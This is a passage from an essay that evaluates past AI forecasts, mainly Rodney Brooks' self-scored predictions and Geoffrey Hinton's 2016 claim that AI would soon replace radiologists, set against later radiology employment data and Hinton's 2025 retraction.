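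These predictions will probably hold, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. A forecaster who says that a robot will not do something before 2028 is correct if it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. The predictions were bolder in 2018, when many people expected rapid progress, and Brooks says progress has mostly been slower than even he thought. He also scores the predictions himself, and he has added a category for achievements that resemble what he predicted would not happen yet but, in his view, fall short of what companies had promised.

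### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of the 2012 ImageNet network, said people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were on stage with Hinton, and Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that neither objected.

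Radiologists are still in demand. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiologists interviewed by CNN attribute the growth to more medical imaging and an ageing population. An American College of Radiology study, quoted in New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025), projects that the workforce will grow through 2055.

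Meanwhile, radiologists have begun using AI in their work. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist who helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Smithsonian Magazine that even a program more reliable than a skilled radiologist would make some mistakes that a person would not. Someone therefore has to check its decisions, even though most will be right.

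Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists working with AI to interpret most medical images.

The five-year prediction is *refuted*, and the ten-year version will almost certainly be refuted too at the end of 2026. The narrower claim about images is *undecided*, because he never specified which images or what would count as doing better. Employment figures can't show whether that claim is true, since a hospital might keep its radiologists even if software read every scan more accurately. They are relevant to his advice, which assumed that better software would leave too little work for new radiologists. The physician who wrote the New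 Republic article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

Hinton's remark is a poor guide to how well AI researchers forecast, because people repeat it largely for being so confident and so wrong. A list published in advance is a fairer test because it includes the failures as well as the successes, but the forecaster still chooses the questions. Brundage's score, for example, would have been 0.23 without his easy forecast that human-level AI would not arrive in 2017. The researchers who expected AI to need until about 2050 to match the best Putnam entrants made a larger error than Hinton in the opposite direction, but hardly anyone quotes their forecast.
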